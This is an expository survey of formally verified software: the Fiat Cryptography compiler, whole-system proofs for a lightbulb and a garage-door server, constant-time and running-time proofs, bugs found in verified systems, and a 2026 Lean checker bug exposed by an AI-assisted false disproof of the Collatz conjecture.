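The proofs so far are about whole numbers of any size, but a machine word can only hold numbers up to a limit. Fiat Cryptography therefore computes a range for every variable from given ranges for the inputs. If a1 and b1 can each be as large as 2^31, their sum can reach 2^32, which is one more than a 32-bit word can hold, so the sum gets a 64-bit word. If a2 is at most 2^31 and b2 is at most 2^30, their sum is at most 2^31 + 2^30, which fits in 32 bits. The group proved in Rocq that this analysis is sound, so no intermediate result can overflow its word.

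Ranges alone are sometimes too crude. For example, one fast multiplication method computes (a + b)(c + d) − ac. If all four variables lie between 0 and 9, a simple analysis finds the ranges of the product and ac separately, so it allows a result as low as 0 − 81. The result is never negative, because the expression equals ad + bc + bd. For such cases, the programmer writes both versions, and a tactic proves them equal. The compiler takes the range from the second version and generates code for the first.

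At the end, a simple program prints the result as source code. By 2020, it could print C, Go and Rust.

### What the theorem covers

For multiplication modulo p, the theorem has this form:

    if    every piece of s and t is within its allowed range,
    then  value (mul s t) mod p  =  (value s × value t) mod p,
    and   every piece of mul s t is within its allowed range.

Here `mul` is the low-level code and `value` turns the pieces back into a single number. A reader needs to understand only `value` and ordinary arithmetic, so this specification is far shorter than seL4's.

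The result does not have to be smaller than p. For the toy prime, both 21 and 50 are acceptable answers to 20 × 17. This is deliberate, because full reduction after every step would waste time. A program must still convert the final number to its standard form before sending or comparing it, and three of the 26 bugs in the survey were mistakes in such conversions.

The trusted base consists of Rocq's proof checker, the theorem statement, the program that prints the code, and the C compiler with its tools. It does not include the script that chooses how to split the numbers for a new prime. A bad choice may produce slow code or none at all, but the proof rules out incorrect code.

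The C compiler is the weakest item on this list. When Erbsen and colleagues first ran their code for P-256, it gave wrong answers because GCC 7.1.1 had compiled it incorrectly. Another compiler, Clang 4.0, crashed while compiling it. The group wanted to use a verified compiler but found that the existing ones did not use the processor well enough.

To prevent timing leaks, the generated code uses only operations that usually take the same time for all inputs. This works only if the C compiler preserves that property, and the group has since proved that a compiler of its own does. The theorem also doesn't cover the code that calls the arithmetic, such as the handwritten curve code in the cryptographic library BoringSSL.

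In his conference slides *Fiat Cryptography*, Chlipala (2022) puts the whole library at about 38,000 lines, some of which belong in Rocq's standard library. He gives no figure in person-years, and jokes that the project depended "solely on cheap student labor". The effort per line of output would mean little anyway, because supporting another prime takes very little new code and no new proof.

### Speed, and a random search for faster code

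Erbsen and colleagues measured how many processor cycles one multiplication on Curve25519 takes, a task that needs thousands of operations modulo the prime:

| Implementation | Form | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| amd64-64 | assembly | 151,586 |
| Fiat Cryptography | generated C | 152,195 |
| sandy2x | assembly | 154,313 |
| HACL* | verified C | 154,982 |
| donna64 | handwritten C | 168,502 |

The paper warns that a small change in the processor or compiler could reorder the fastest entries. The Fiat figure also reflects an optimization that the group added for this one prime. Without it, the code took 174,637 cycles. By 2020, the group had built the optimization into the general algorithm, but the updated comparison also included a newer assembly program that took only 121,444 cycles.

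For P-256, the generated code lagged further behind assembly. The best generated version took 1,143 cycles for one point addition, about the same as OpenSSL's C code at 1,151, while OpenSSL's assembly took roughly 550 to 650. The generated version was also much slower when compiled with GCC or Clang instead of Intel's compiler, taking more than 1,800 cycles.

To test how general the method was, the group collected about 80 primes from the archives of a mailing list on elliptic curves. Chlipala says only a few were terrible ideas from newcomers. When compilation succeeded, the generated code ran 1.25 to 10 times as fast as code built on GMP, a standard library for large numbers. Before this, few people would have spent weeks writing fast code for a prime that hardly anyone uses.

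CryptOpt, a 2023 project by an international team that includes Chlipala, Erbsen and Gross, addresses both the gap to assembly and the need to trust the C compiler. It searches for good assembly by translating Fiat's low-level code into assembly and making random changes that should not affect the result, such as reordering operations. It measures each new version on the actual processor and keeps it if it is faster. The blog post *Paper notes* compares this search to a fuzzer, a tool that bombards a program with random inputs to find bugs.

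CryptOpt uses translation validation rather than a proof of the search itself. A checker proves that the winning program and the original Fiat code compute the same function, so users no longer have to trust a C compiler for this code.

### HACL*, the main alternative

HACL* is a verified cryptographic library written in F*, a language in which an automatic solver searches for the proofs. It is part of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. According to Ahman and colleagues, the project aimed to build verified drop-in replacements for the software behind HTTPS.

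HACL* includes the encryption and other functions that a secure connection needs, as well as the kind of arithmetic that Fiat Cryptography covers. Its programmers write each algorithm in a restricted part of F*, prove it correct with the solver's help and translate it to C. Secret values have a special type that stops the program from leaking them through its timing.

The disadvantage is a larger trusted base, which includes the solver and the tool that turns programs into queries for it. In 2019, Erbsen and colleagues knew of no earlier project that had verified fast code for several curves, or several versions for one curve. A predecessor of HACL* had verified code for P-256, but it ran more than 100 times slower than competitive versions.

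Chlipala concedes that practitioners "don't seem to be swayed too much by such things" as the size of the trusted base, and that HACL* offers them the same benefit. According to *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021), HACL* and the related library EverCrypt provide code for the Linux kernel, Firefox and the Tezos blockchain. Firefox uses both HACL* and Fiat Cryptography, according to Mozilla's *Performance Improvements via Formally Verified Cryptography in Firefox*. Firefox 57 introduced verified code for Curve25519, Firefox 60 added two algorithms for encrypting the data itself, and Mozilla later replaced its 32-bit version of Curve25519 with code from Fiat Cryptography.

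### How the code reached most browsers

Google was the first large user of the generated code, which it included in BoringSSL, its own version of OpenSSL. Chrome, Android and most of Google's servers use BoringSSL. Chrome 64, from early 2018, contained the generated code for Curve25519, and Chrome 65 added P-256.

In a talk in November of that year, Chlipala (2018) said that the code had "a small but important role" in about half of all HTTPS connections from browsers. The 2019 paper bases this estimate on Chrome's share of the browser market, about 60%, and the share of connections that used one of the two curves, about 90%, which together make 54%. The most recent estimate, in Chlipala's slides of May 2022, is "probably over 95%". The slides refer to a list of adopters but show no calculation, so this number is less certain than the first. Both estimates come from the group itself. Chlipala's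 2026 essay, *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, gives no percentage but tells readers that they are probably using the output of a verified compiler to read it.

Other programmers also use the code. Lib.rs, an index of packages for the Rust language, lists 2,167 packages that can use it when they run, but only 50 of them require it.

Jonathan Protzenko of Microsoft Research, one of the developers of HACL*, told MIT News that the adoption showed large software projects were coming to see insecure cryptography as a liability. Chlipala gives formal proof less credit for the adoption. He says the BoringSSL developers were generally cautious about bugs but also had old code that nobody wanted to change. They had never considered a specialized 32-bit version of P-256 worth writing, for example, and with Fiat Cryptography they could generate one.

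The fast 64-bit code for Curve25519 has a similar history. BoringSSL was using handwritten assembly, and somebody suggested speeding up certain operations with tables of precomputed values. The developers did not think it worthwhile to modify and review the assembly, so they generated new C code, without asking the group for help, and combined it with handwritten code for the tables. The new version was more than twice as fast as the old one. The speedup came from the tables, but easily generated code made them practical.

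Chlipala therefore leaves open whether formal methods made the difference or whether "folks just wanted a new kind of compiler". He suggests that the proofs may have helped indirectly by letting a small group build a reliable compiler sooner. BoringSSL's choices for P-256 support his doubts about how much the proofs themselves mattered. Its developers replaced their C code with verified code, but kept the faster, unverified assembly as an option for servers, where they can patch bugs quickly.

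## A lightbulb and a garage-door opener proved as whole systems

Fiat Cryptography and DFSCQ both ran into bugs in the unverified software around them. The obvious remedy is to verify that software too, but separate proofs may still leave a gap between them.

Suppose one team verifies a network driver and another verifies a program that uses it. The driver reports each packet's length, which its specification defines to include the four-byte checksum at the end. The second team assumes the length excludes the checksum. Both proofs are valid, but the program will read the checksum as part of every message.

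Erbsen, in *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, an MIT thesis that Chlipala supervised, proposes a way to rule this out. Developers write the specification of each interface in a proof assistant and prove the code on both sides against it. They then combine the results into one theorem about the whole system. If I is the specification of the driver, the argument goes like this:

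    the driver satisfies I
    with any driver that satisfies I, the program meets its specification
    so the program and this driver together meet the program's specification

The last line doesn't mention the interface I, so people who rely on that line don't have to read I or agree with it. Even a strange interface does no harm if both teams follow it. If I counts the checksum, the second team's proof fails, and if it doesn't, the first team's does.

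### The lightbulb, layer by layer

*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a lightbulb switched on and off over a network. The application, device drivers, compiler and processor form one mathematical object in Rocq, with one proof that the whole system works. According to the summary of a 2020 talk at PLDI, a programming languages conference, the group first built the device with conventional tools. The main parts were also designed separately, so fitting them together was a real test of the method.

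The application and drivers are written in Bedrock2, the group's small language, which resembles early C. Every variable contains a machine word, and memory is one long row of bytes. A pointer is an ordinary number that a program can add to, compare or print. Unlike CompCert's version of C, Bedrock2 defines what all of these operations do, which makes it easier to verify code that manages memory.

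The compiler translates Bedrock2 into machine code for RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may use without a licence. It has six phases and one intermediate language, far fewer than CompCert. The first phase, for example, breaks up nested expressions:

    x = a + b * c      becomes      t = b * c
                                    x = a + t

Later phases remove unused code, assign variables to registers and move variables to the stack when the registers run out.

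The compiler's proof relies on a definition in Rocq of what each RISC-V instruction does, and the processor's proof has to show that the processor follows that definition. The processor was designed in Kami, which Chlipala and others presented in 2017 as a framework for proving hardware designs correct one module at a time. Kami can also translate a design into circuits for an FPGA, a chip that people can rewire after buying it. A processor may begin one instruction before it has finished the previous one, and its proof has to show that this overlap doesn't change any program's results.

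### A theorem about inputs and outputs

The specification describes the device's trace, which is the sequence of its inputs and outputs since someone switched it on. Without the details of how the processor talks to the network chip, it allows traces of this kind:

    start-up, then any number of rounds, and in each round one of these:
      no packet has arrived
      an invalid packet arrives
      the command "on" arrives, and the lamp switches on
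      the command "off" arrives, and the lamp switches off

If the lamp switches on after an invalid packet, the trace doesn't fit. The final theorem is roughly this:

    if    the memory contains the compiled program when the processor starts,
    then  every trace the processor can produce is the beginning
          of a trace that the specification allows.

The phrase "the beginning" is needed because somebody may look at the device after a command has arrived but before the lamp has changed. The theorem covers every possible packet, including one an attacker built to overflow a buffer.

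Three definitions that would normally belong to the trusted base have dropped out of this statement:

| Interface | Proofs that rely on it | Proof that establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications of the drivers | application | drivers |
| Semantics of Bedrock2 | application and drivers | compiler |
| Semantics of RISC-V | compiler | processor |

If the RISC-V definition wrongly made the "add" instruction subtract, the lightbulb would still work. To satisfy their proofs, the compiler would have to use "add" for subtraction and the processor's circuit would have to subtract when it ran "add". The processor would fail on other people's RISC-V programs, but the theorem doesn't cover those.

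Readers still have to trust Rocq's proof checker, the description of permitted traces and the meaning of Kami's hardware language. They also have to trust the tools that turn the design into a configured chip, the chip itself and the network hardware attached to it. According to the PLDI summary, the proofs use only standard axioms.

Loow, Kumar and colleagues (2019) had already proved a theorem of this kind, about running a verified compiler on a verified processor. But Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues say that all previous projects had made the task easier by limiting how programs interact with the outside world, inventing simplified instruction sets or using unrealistic input and output.

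A theorem in the form above would also hold for a device that never does anything, since an empty trace is the beginning of every trace. It also sets no time limit, so the lamp could respond a week late and still satisfy it.

### The garage-door opener

A garage-door opener needs more protection than a lamp because it must ignore commands from strangers. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, verified a small server that does this. It stores a single bit, which a network message can flip only if the message passes a check based on public-key cryptography.

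The server is one file of machine code that runs directly on a microcontroller. It has no operating system or standard library, so there is no equivalent of the Linux and Haskell code that FSCQ's users have to trust. It also can't request more memory. If its stack grew too large, it could overwrite other data, so the proof includes a fixed limit on how much memory the server uses.

The main addition to the lightbulb's software is cryptography, which required very different kinds of proof. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* lists computer algebra for equations about elliptic curves, symbolic execution (which follows a program with unknown values in its variables), tools that turn annotated code into statements to prove, and ordinary hand-guided proofs about functional programs and compilers. Each of these tools is justified in Rocq, whereas in a conventional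 project each would have its own model of the code and need to be trusted separately. The final theorem is stated only in terms of machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves.

The theorem is that the server responds to packets as the specification prescribes, and the specification describes the check as a mathematical formula. To conclude that only the owner can open the door, we also have to assume that nobody can pass the check without the owner's secret key, and that the owner has kept the key secret. The first assumption depends on certain problems about elliptic curves being hard to solve. Cryptographers have failed to find a fast way to solve them on ordinary computers, but nobody has proved that there isn't one.

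The garage-door theorem stops at machine code, so unlike the lightbulb theorem, it leaves the semantics of RISC-V and the microcontroller in the trusted base. But it covers more about whether the device keeps answering. Erbsen describes the server as proved to "always eventually" satisfy its specification, which means that it can't get stuck in an endless loop and that a device that does nothing would fail the theorem.

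### Omnisemantics

Programmers can't predict everything that will happen when programs like these run. A packet may contain anything, and a programmer doesn't know where in memory the compiler will put a temporary array. Leroy's compiler proof avoided most such uncertainty by using deterministic languages. Chlipala's group instead used a style of semantics that handles it directly. *Omnisemantics* (Charguéraud, Chlipala and colleagues, 2023) explains this style in detail.

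A traditional semantics relates a starting state to one outcome that the program may reach. Omnisemantics relates it to a set of outcomes. The statement

    program ⇓ Q

means that every possible run of the program finishes without an error and ends with an outcome in the set Q. Take `rand 2`, which returns either 0 or 1:

    rand 2 ⇓ {0, 1}         true
    rand 2 ⇓ {0, 1, 7}      true
    rand 2 ⇓ {0}            false, because the result may be 1

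The second line is true because Q may contain outcomes that never happen, much as the postcondition of a Hoare triple may be weaker than necessary. Requiring Q to be the exact set of outcomes makes the rules more awkward and is rarely useful.

We work out what a longer program does by following its steps in order. Suppose the next step divides 10 by the random number plus 1. We already know the number is in {0, 1}, so we check both values. The result is 10 for 0 and 5 for 1, so the whole program satisfies `⇓ {5, 10}`.

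Suppose a programmer forgets the "plus 1". In a traditional semantics, we can still show that the program may end with 10, because it does when the random number is 1, but this doesn't reveal the crash when the number is 0. In omnisemantics, the program has no valid Q, because one of its two runs fails.

The correctness of a compiler also becomes easy to state:

    if  program ⇓ Q,  then  compile program ⇓ Q

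The compiler may remove choices. For instance, it could replace `rand 2` with the constant 0, because 0 belongs to every Q that `rand 2` satisfies. But it can't add an outcome that the source program rules out.

Omnisemantics also makes this theorem easier to prove. The seL4 team's method of working backwards from the more detailed version is awkward for a compiler because one source step often becomes several machine steps, and the proof has to define what each intermediate state corresponds to. With omnisemantics, the proof can follow the source program in order and show what the compiled code does for each part.

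A rule could be missing a condition. The rule for `rand n` requires that n be greater than 0 and that every number from 0 to n − 1 be in Q. Without the first condition, `rand 0` would satisfy every Q, even the empty set, because there would be no numbers to check. Charguéraud and colleagues call such omissions perhaps the main weakness of the method. Their remedy is to prove that the rules agree with a traditional semantics, and to trust that semantics instead.

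### Proving that code doesn't leak secrets through timing

An attacker who measures how long the garage-door server takes to reject a message might learn something about its key. Programmers guard against this by writing "constant-time" code, whose running time must not depend on secrets, though it may vary for other reasons.

Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, keep a second record alongside the trace of inputs and outputs. This leakage trace lists every memory address the program reads or writes and the result of every test that decides what it does next. It doesn't list the values in memory. A function that swaps the contents of addresses a and b reads a, reads b, writes a and writes b, so its leakage trace is always

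    a, b, a, b

whatever the two values are. The function is constant-time if the values are secret and the addresses are public. In general, a program is constant-time if its leakage trace depends only on public information:

    there is a function f such that, for all secrets and all public inputs,
    leakage trace = f (public inputs)

The order of the words means we have to choose f before anyone chooses the secrets. Otherwise, we could always pick an f with the secret written into it, and every program would pass.

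The definition by Conoly and colleagues describes one run at a time, whereas the confidentiality proofs for seL4 and DiskSec compare two. One run is enough because the same function f applies to every run. The definition therefore fits omnisemantics without special machinery.

Writing the definition down can also show that a program leaks more than its author intended. Here is a login procedure:

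    username = input
    password = look up username
    attempt  = input
    if attempt = password then print "hooray" else print "wrong"

The specification must allow f to depend on both the username and whether the two passwords are equal. The last line tests whether the passwords match, and the result of that test goes into the leakage trace, so a specification that allows f to depend only on the username is false. Leaking whether the passwords match is harmless, since the program prints the answer anyway.

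Temporary arrays are a harder problem because the compiler decides where to put them, and the program leaks their addresses by using them. Two runs with identical inputs may have different leakage traces, so no f exists even for a harmless program. Allowing any address would be dangerous, since a bad compiler could choose addresses that reveal the key. Earlier work had adapted 17 of CompCert's 20 passes to preserve constant time, but only for languages in which this problem can't arise.

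Conoly and colleagues let an unknown function choose each address, with the leakage trace so far as its only input. An attacker already knows everything in that trace, so the address can't reveal anything new. A constant-time program's leakage may then depend on public inputs and on the unknown function. Their first attempt mistakenly left the chosen addresses out of the trace. If a program created two arrays with no leak in between, the function received the same trace twice and had to return the same address for both arrays.

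The compiler's new proof shows that compiled code keeps the property. The final theorems are about RISC-V machine code, and the only definition left to trust is the semantics of that code. The semantics now also specifies what each instruction leaks. For example, an addition leaks nothing about its inputs, while a load from memory leaks the address.

For the example programs, the constant-time proof took about a tenth as much effort as proving that the code uses memory safely. Most examples took less than a working day to write, specify and prove. The slowest, a decoding step from the encryption scheme Kyber, took less than a week.

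These theorems don't cover the processor, whose proof the group left for future work. Modern fast processors predict the result of a test and start running the code that would come next before the test finishes. The Spectre attacks exploit this, and code that is constant-time by the definition above can still be vulnerable to them.

### Proving that the lamp responds in time

A constant-time program may still be slow. For some machines this is a safety problem, because a valve that closes too late can let a tank overflow. *Foundational Verification of Running-Time Bounds for Interactive Programs* (Tockman, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extended Bedrock2 so that a specification can also bound a function's running time.

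The limit can depend on what happens while the program runs. A controller might have plenty of time while the tank is half empty but very little once a sensor detects that the tank is nearly full. Programmers prove such limits for their source code, and the compiler's proof extends them to the machine code, so nobody has to analyse each new program's machine code by hand.

The group tested this on the lightbulb controller, according to a master's thesis with the same title. The new theorem limits the time between the arrival of a packet and the change in the lamp. The theorem is still about the formal semantics of machine code, so an engineer has to know how long the actual processor takes to execute its instructions to convert that limit to seconds.

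### Are these devices too simple?

Switching a lamp and opening a door are about the easiest jobs for a networked computer. The lightbulb came out of DeepSpec, a project to connect proofs about different parts of computer systems, and the group acknowledged in its summary at PLDI that the lightbulb's pieces were "significantly simpler" than the project had planned. Chlipala says that in his first years at MIT he often chose fairly simple but important programs because it was easier to prove everything about them.

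*Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), a paper from an outside team, says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet verified a realistic and fast driver for a non-trivial device. The lightbulb's Ethernet driver had been verified four years earlier, so it evidently didn't meet this standard. The Pancake team then verified a fast driver for a network card, using a compiler built on the verified compiler CakeML. But an automatic solver checks the driver's code, so the trusted base is larger than the lightbulb's.

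Later projects reused much of the lightbulb work, which is the best answer to the objection. The goal was to let people extend one part without revising the proofs of the others. The garage-door server reused Bedrock2 and its compiler, and the work on timing and running time added new properties to both. Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala used the same tools for a processor that has no multiplication instruction. When the processor encounters one in a program, it jumps to a software routine that does the multiplication. The routine combines Bedrock2 code with handwritten assembly, and the proof covers its final machine code.

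This is good evidence that the method can be reused, though nearly all of it comes from the same group. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for larger systems. Erbsen describes the work up to 2023 as an effort by several people over several years, which is a lot for two small devices, even if much of it went into tools. The 2024 paper also reports that productivity varied widely between combinations of tools and tasks, so the effort needed for a larger system would be hard to predict from these two.

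Unlike these devices, a phone or a server runs many programs at once on several processor cores, and much of its code was written by people who never planned to prove it correct. Larger systems are also harder to specify. We can describe everything a lightbulb should do in a few lines, but nobody has a description like that for a web browser.

Chlipala has since turned to fast parallel computers, partly because he wants to apply proofs to the systems that matter most. He still wants one machine-checked proof to cover everything from a high-level program down to the circuits, but he now thinks the languages and hardware in between need redesigning. In his view, a machine language that runs one instruction after another and hides the movement of data is no longer a good foundation.

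## Bugs found in verified software

Several groups of researchers have tested verified systems and found bugs in every one they examined. Three studies, of a compiler, three distributed systems and a file system, found 25 bugs in total. The bugs were in unproved code, specifications and the tools that check proofs, not in the algorithms proved correct. Many came from wrong assumptions about the network or the machine.

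### Three searches for bugs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If one version printed a different number from the others, its compiler was probably wrong. This test works only for programs with a single correct meaning, so much of the work on Csmith went into avoiding the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined.

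Over three years the group reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other main free compiler. Csmith also found bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code. But by early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no such bugs, after about six years of processor time spent looking.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that run on several servers and have to stay consistent when a server crashes or the network is unreliable. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of the same service on several machines. Chapar, which Chlipala co-wrote, stores values under keys. IronFleet's proofs use Dafny, and the other two use Rocq. The researchers spent more than eight months reading code and specifications, testing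 the systems while disrupting the network and the disk, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

In 2018, Jayashree Mohan and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested file systems more systematically. Their tools generated short sequences of file operations, simulated a crash after a program had asked to save its data, and checked whether the data survived. They found ten new bugs in Linux file systems and one in FSCQ.

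| Systems | Unproved code | Specification or semantics | Verification tools | Proved algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| FSCQ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out a handful of crashes in CompCert itself. Leroy's theorem allows those, because a compiler that crashes produces no code.

### Unproved code

One of the CompCert bugs affected this function:

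    int bar (unsigned x) {
      return -1 <= (1 && x);
    }

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1. Both are greater than −1, so the function should always return 1, but CompCert 1.6 made it return 0. C has separate rules for comparing signed and unsigned numbers, and −1 read as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,295. The unverified front end, which works out the types, chose the wrong rule, and the verified passes preserved that error in the compiled code. Partly because of these reports, Leroy extended the proof to cover such conversions.

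Verdi had eight bugs, all in its unproved code or in the way its code ran under OCaml. A Verdi server saves a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events. One bug erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. FSCQ's crash conditions would have exposed this mistake. Another bug let a client insert a second command into a request, because Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't mark those inside a client's data. After such a request, clients received responses to the wrong requests.

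The FSCQ bug was in the code that connects its Haskell program to C. An optimization there mishandled `fdatasync`, the call that flushes a file's contents to disk, so some of the flushed data could be missing after a crash.

The software that runs a verified program can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random tests of a version of the compression library zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. It reports a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on.

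The surest remedy is to prove more of the system. IronFleet had the fewest unproved components of the three distributed systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs of this kind in it. Testing takes less work, and it can focus on the few hundred lines where proved code meets the rest. The group built a testing toolkit that duplicates and reorders network packets, interrupts disk writes and returns spurious errors. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so it would probably catch a smaller share of new ones.

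### Specifications that allow too much

If a client of a replicated service gets no answer, it sends its request again, and the service shouldn't carry out the same request, such as a payment, twice. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that they had known about the omission and their definition of correctness didn't include this guarantee. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

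Chapar's specification bug was a slip in the check for an example program. In the program, one client uploads a photo and then announces it in a post. Another client who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The check tested the post a second time instead of the photo, so it could never fail.

Both bugs suggest testing a specification by damaging the program on purpose and checking whether the proof still succeeds. The group automated this with a tool that disables statements and conditions in IronFleet's code. If a damaged version passes, either the disabled code was unnecessary or the specification is missing something. Another test is to use the specification in a proof about an application, which is how Chen and colleagues discovered that DFSCQ's description of `read` was nearly useless.

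Neither method helps with a requirement that nobody thought of. Tests of the Lean version of zlib also found a denial-of-service vulnerability that its specification did not rule out.

### Wrong assumptions about the network and the machine

Chapar promises causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. Fonseca and colleagues broke this promise in four steps:

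1. Client A stores "NA" under `key`, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under `key-effect`.
3. The network delivers A's first message again, and a server sets `key` back to "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply", then looks up `key` and finds "NA".

C now has the reply without the request. The algorithm assumes a reliable network, but Chapar's servers sent their updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. The table lists this as a bug in unproved code because that code should have filtered out the duplicates.

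Memory caused a similar problem in Verdi. One of its functions is correct in Rocq, where a function can call itself any number of times, but the OCaml version ran out of stack space when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. A server trying to catch up could then crash the others one after another. The garage-door server's proof rules out this kind of failure by including a fixed limit on memory.

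Yang and colleagues found a bug in CompCert's formal semantics of PowerPC. Some PowerPC instructions have only 16 bits for a number, but the Rocq definition set no limit. When a function needed 44,432 bytes of stack, CompCert produced an instruction that can't be encoded. The assembler rejected it, so no wrong program resulted.

Developers can fix all three problems in software once they notice them. It helps to disturb the network and disk during tests and to include limits on memory and message size in the specification. Assumptions about the processor are harder to fix.

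### Side channels and seL4

seL4's confidentiality theorem covers what programs can read from memory, but not how long anything takes. This leaves room for attacks through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. Suppose programs A and B take turns on one processor. A fills the cache with its own data and waits. While B runs, its data pushes some of A's out. A then times its own reads, and the slow ones show which parts of the cache B used. If B's memory accesses depend on a secret key, A learns something about the key, even though seL4 has done everything its specification requires.

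The Meltdown attack, published in January 2018, showed that some processors violate an assumption of the seL4 proof, that the hardware enforces memory protection. Many processors start running instructions before checking whether the program is allowed to run them. On a vulnerable processor, a program could read a forbidden byte and use its value to choose one of 256 memory locations to access. The processor then detected the violation and cancelled the instructions, but it didn't undo their effect on the cache. By timing its access to all 256 locations, the program could find the one it had accessed and so learn the byte.

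seL4's developers responded to Meltdown by adding an option for Intel processors that removes most of the kernel's memory from the address space of running programs. Linux adopted a similar defence. In 2019, Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's founders, and his colleagues presented time protection, a general defence against timing leaks. It gives each group of programs its own part of the shared cache and its own copy of the kernel. When the processor switches between groups, the kernel clears the smaller caches and other hidden records of what has just run. It then waits until a fixed time has passed, because the time taken to clear them could itself leak information.

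The group found that ordinary processors don't always have a way to clear everything, so it has asked manufacturers to guarantee one. It has also worked with hardware researchers on a RISC-V processor that has an instruction for this. The group has proved properties of time protection for a general model of an operating system, but seL4's theorem doesn't yet include them.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

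Most of the bugs so far are compatible with a valid proof. The exceptions are two bugs in IronFleet's verification tools, which could let an incorrect program pass as verified. A mistake in a proof checker is similarly dangerous because the checker can then accept a false theorem.

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Mathematicians have worked on the conjecture for nearly a century. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar, a researcher who works on verified proof checkers, published a disproof in Lean he had produced with the help of AI. Lean's proof checker accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker.

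Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the fault in a postmortem, which skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length. It concerns data types defined in terms of other data types. For example, we can define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, Lean replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type made for the purpose. Now suppose we use a container with two parameters instead of a list:

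    Container A b

A container of this kind stores values of type A and never uses b. The auxiliary type therefore doesn't mention b either, and Lean's checker never examined the term supplied for b. Kumar's file supplied a meaningless term and used the resulting type to prove a false statement, from which anything follows, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

Writing this definition in ordinary Lean would produce an error before the definition reached the proof checker. Kumar's file avoided the error by using metaprogramming, which lets Lean programs build definitions and proofs, to send the definition directly to the checker.

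nanoda did examine b, but it had a different bug. When a term extracts one component from a structure, the old version didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The meaningless term was of this kind, so nanoda accepted it. Its developer had fixed the bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. According to the postmortem, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report.

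*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the false proof as a cheeky advertisement for Kumar's company, which uses a verified checker called Candle. It adds that reviewers, including the AI model Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a false statement and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. In the release notes, Lean (2026) warns that the bug also worked against Comparator, the tool recommended for checking proofs from people one doesn't trust.

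It was one of several that summer. Six days earlier, Lean had fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, though that one didn't affect Comparator. Lean's August release notes list three more bugs that could let false theorems through, one of which did affect Comparator.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented another false proof, which relied on a bug in Lean's compiled code for cutting up strings, not in the proof checker. Lean lets people use the result of a compiled program as a step in a proof, but this adds an axiom. The axiom appears in the list of what the theorem depends on, so a reader who checks that list can see that the proof relied on compiled code.

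### Independent checkers

Lean can export a finished proof as a file that contains only definitions and proof terms, with no code to run. Checkers written by other people can then read this file. One of them, Nanoda, is written in Rust and shares no code with the official checker.

The Lean Kernel Arena is a website that runs checkers on the same test files, and it now includes a test based on the Collatz fault. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 entries reject the file. An old official version accepts it, as does an entry that only reads files without checking proofs. The other two give no verdict. This is encouraging, but a rejection doesn't always mean a checker found the mistake, because the site also records nanoda's other failures as rejections, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*.

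Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the checker is unlikely to be in another. This was true of Lean and nanoda, so the false proof needed a separate bug in each. But someone trying to deceive both checkers can exploit a bug in each with a single file. Using several checkers also helps only if they are independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had copied Lean's method for these data types. Users also have to keep every checker up to date, since a current version of nanoda would have rejected Kumar's file.

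A more ambitious remedy is to prove the checker correct. Researchers proved that the machine code of Milawa, an older proof assistant, can never accept "true equals false" as a theorem. People still have to trust the proof assistant that checked this proof. A similar effort for Lean is under way with lean4lean, but Lean's handling of nested data types, where the Collatz fault occurred, was among the last parts without a proof.

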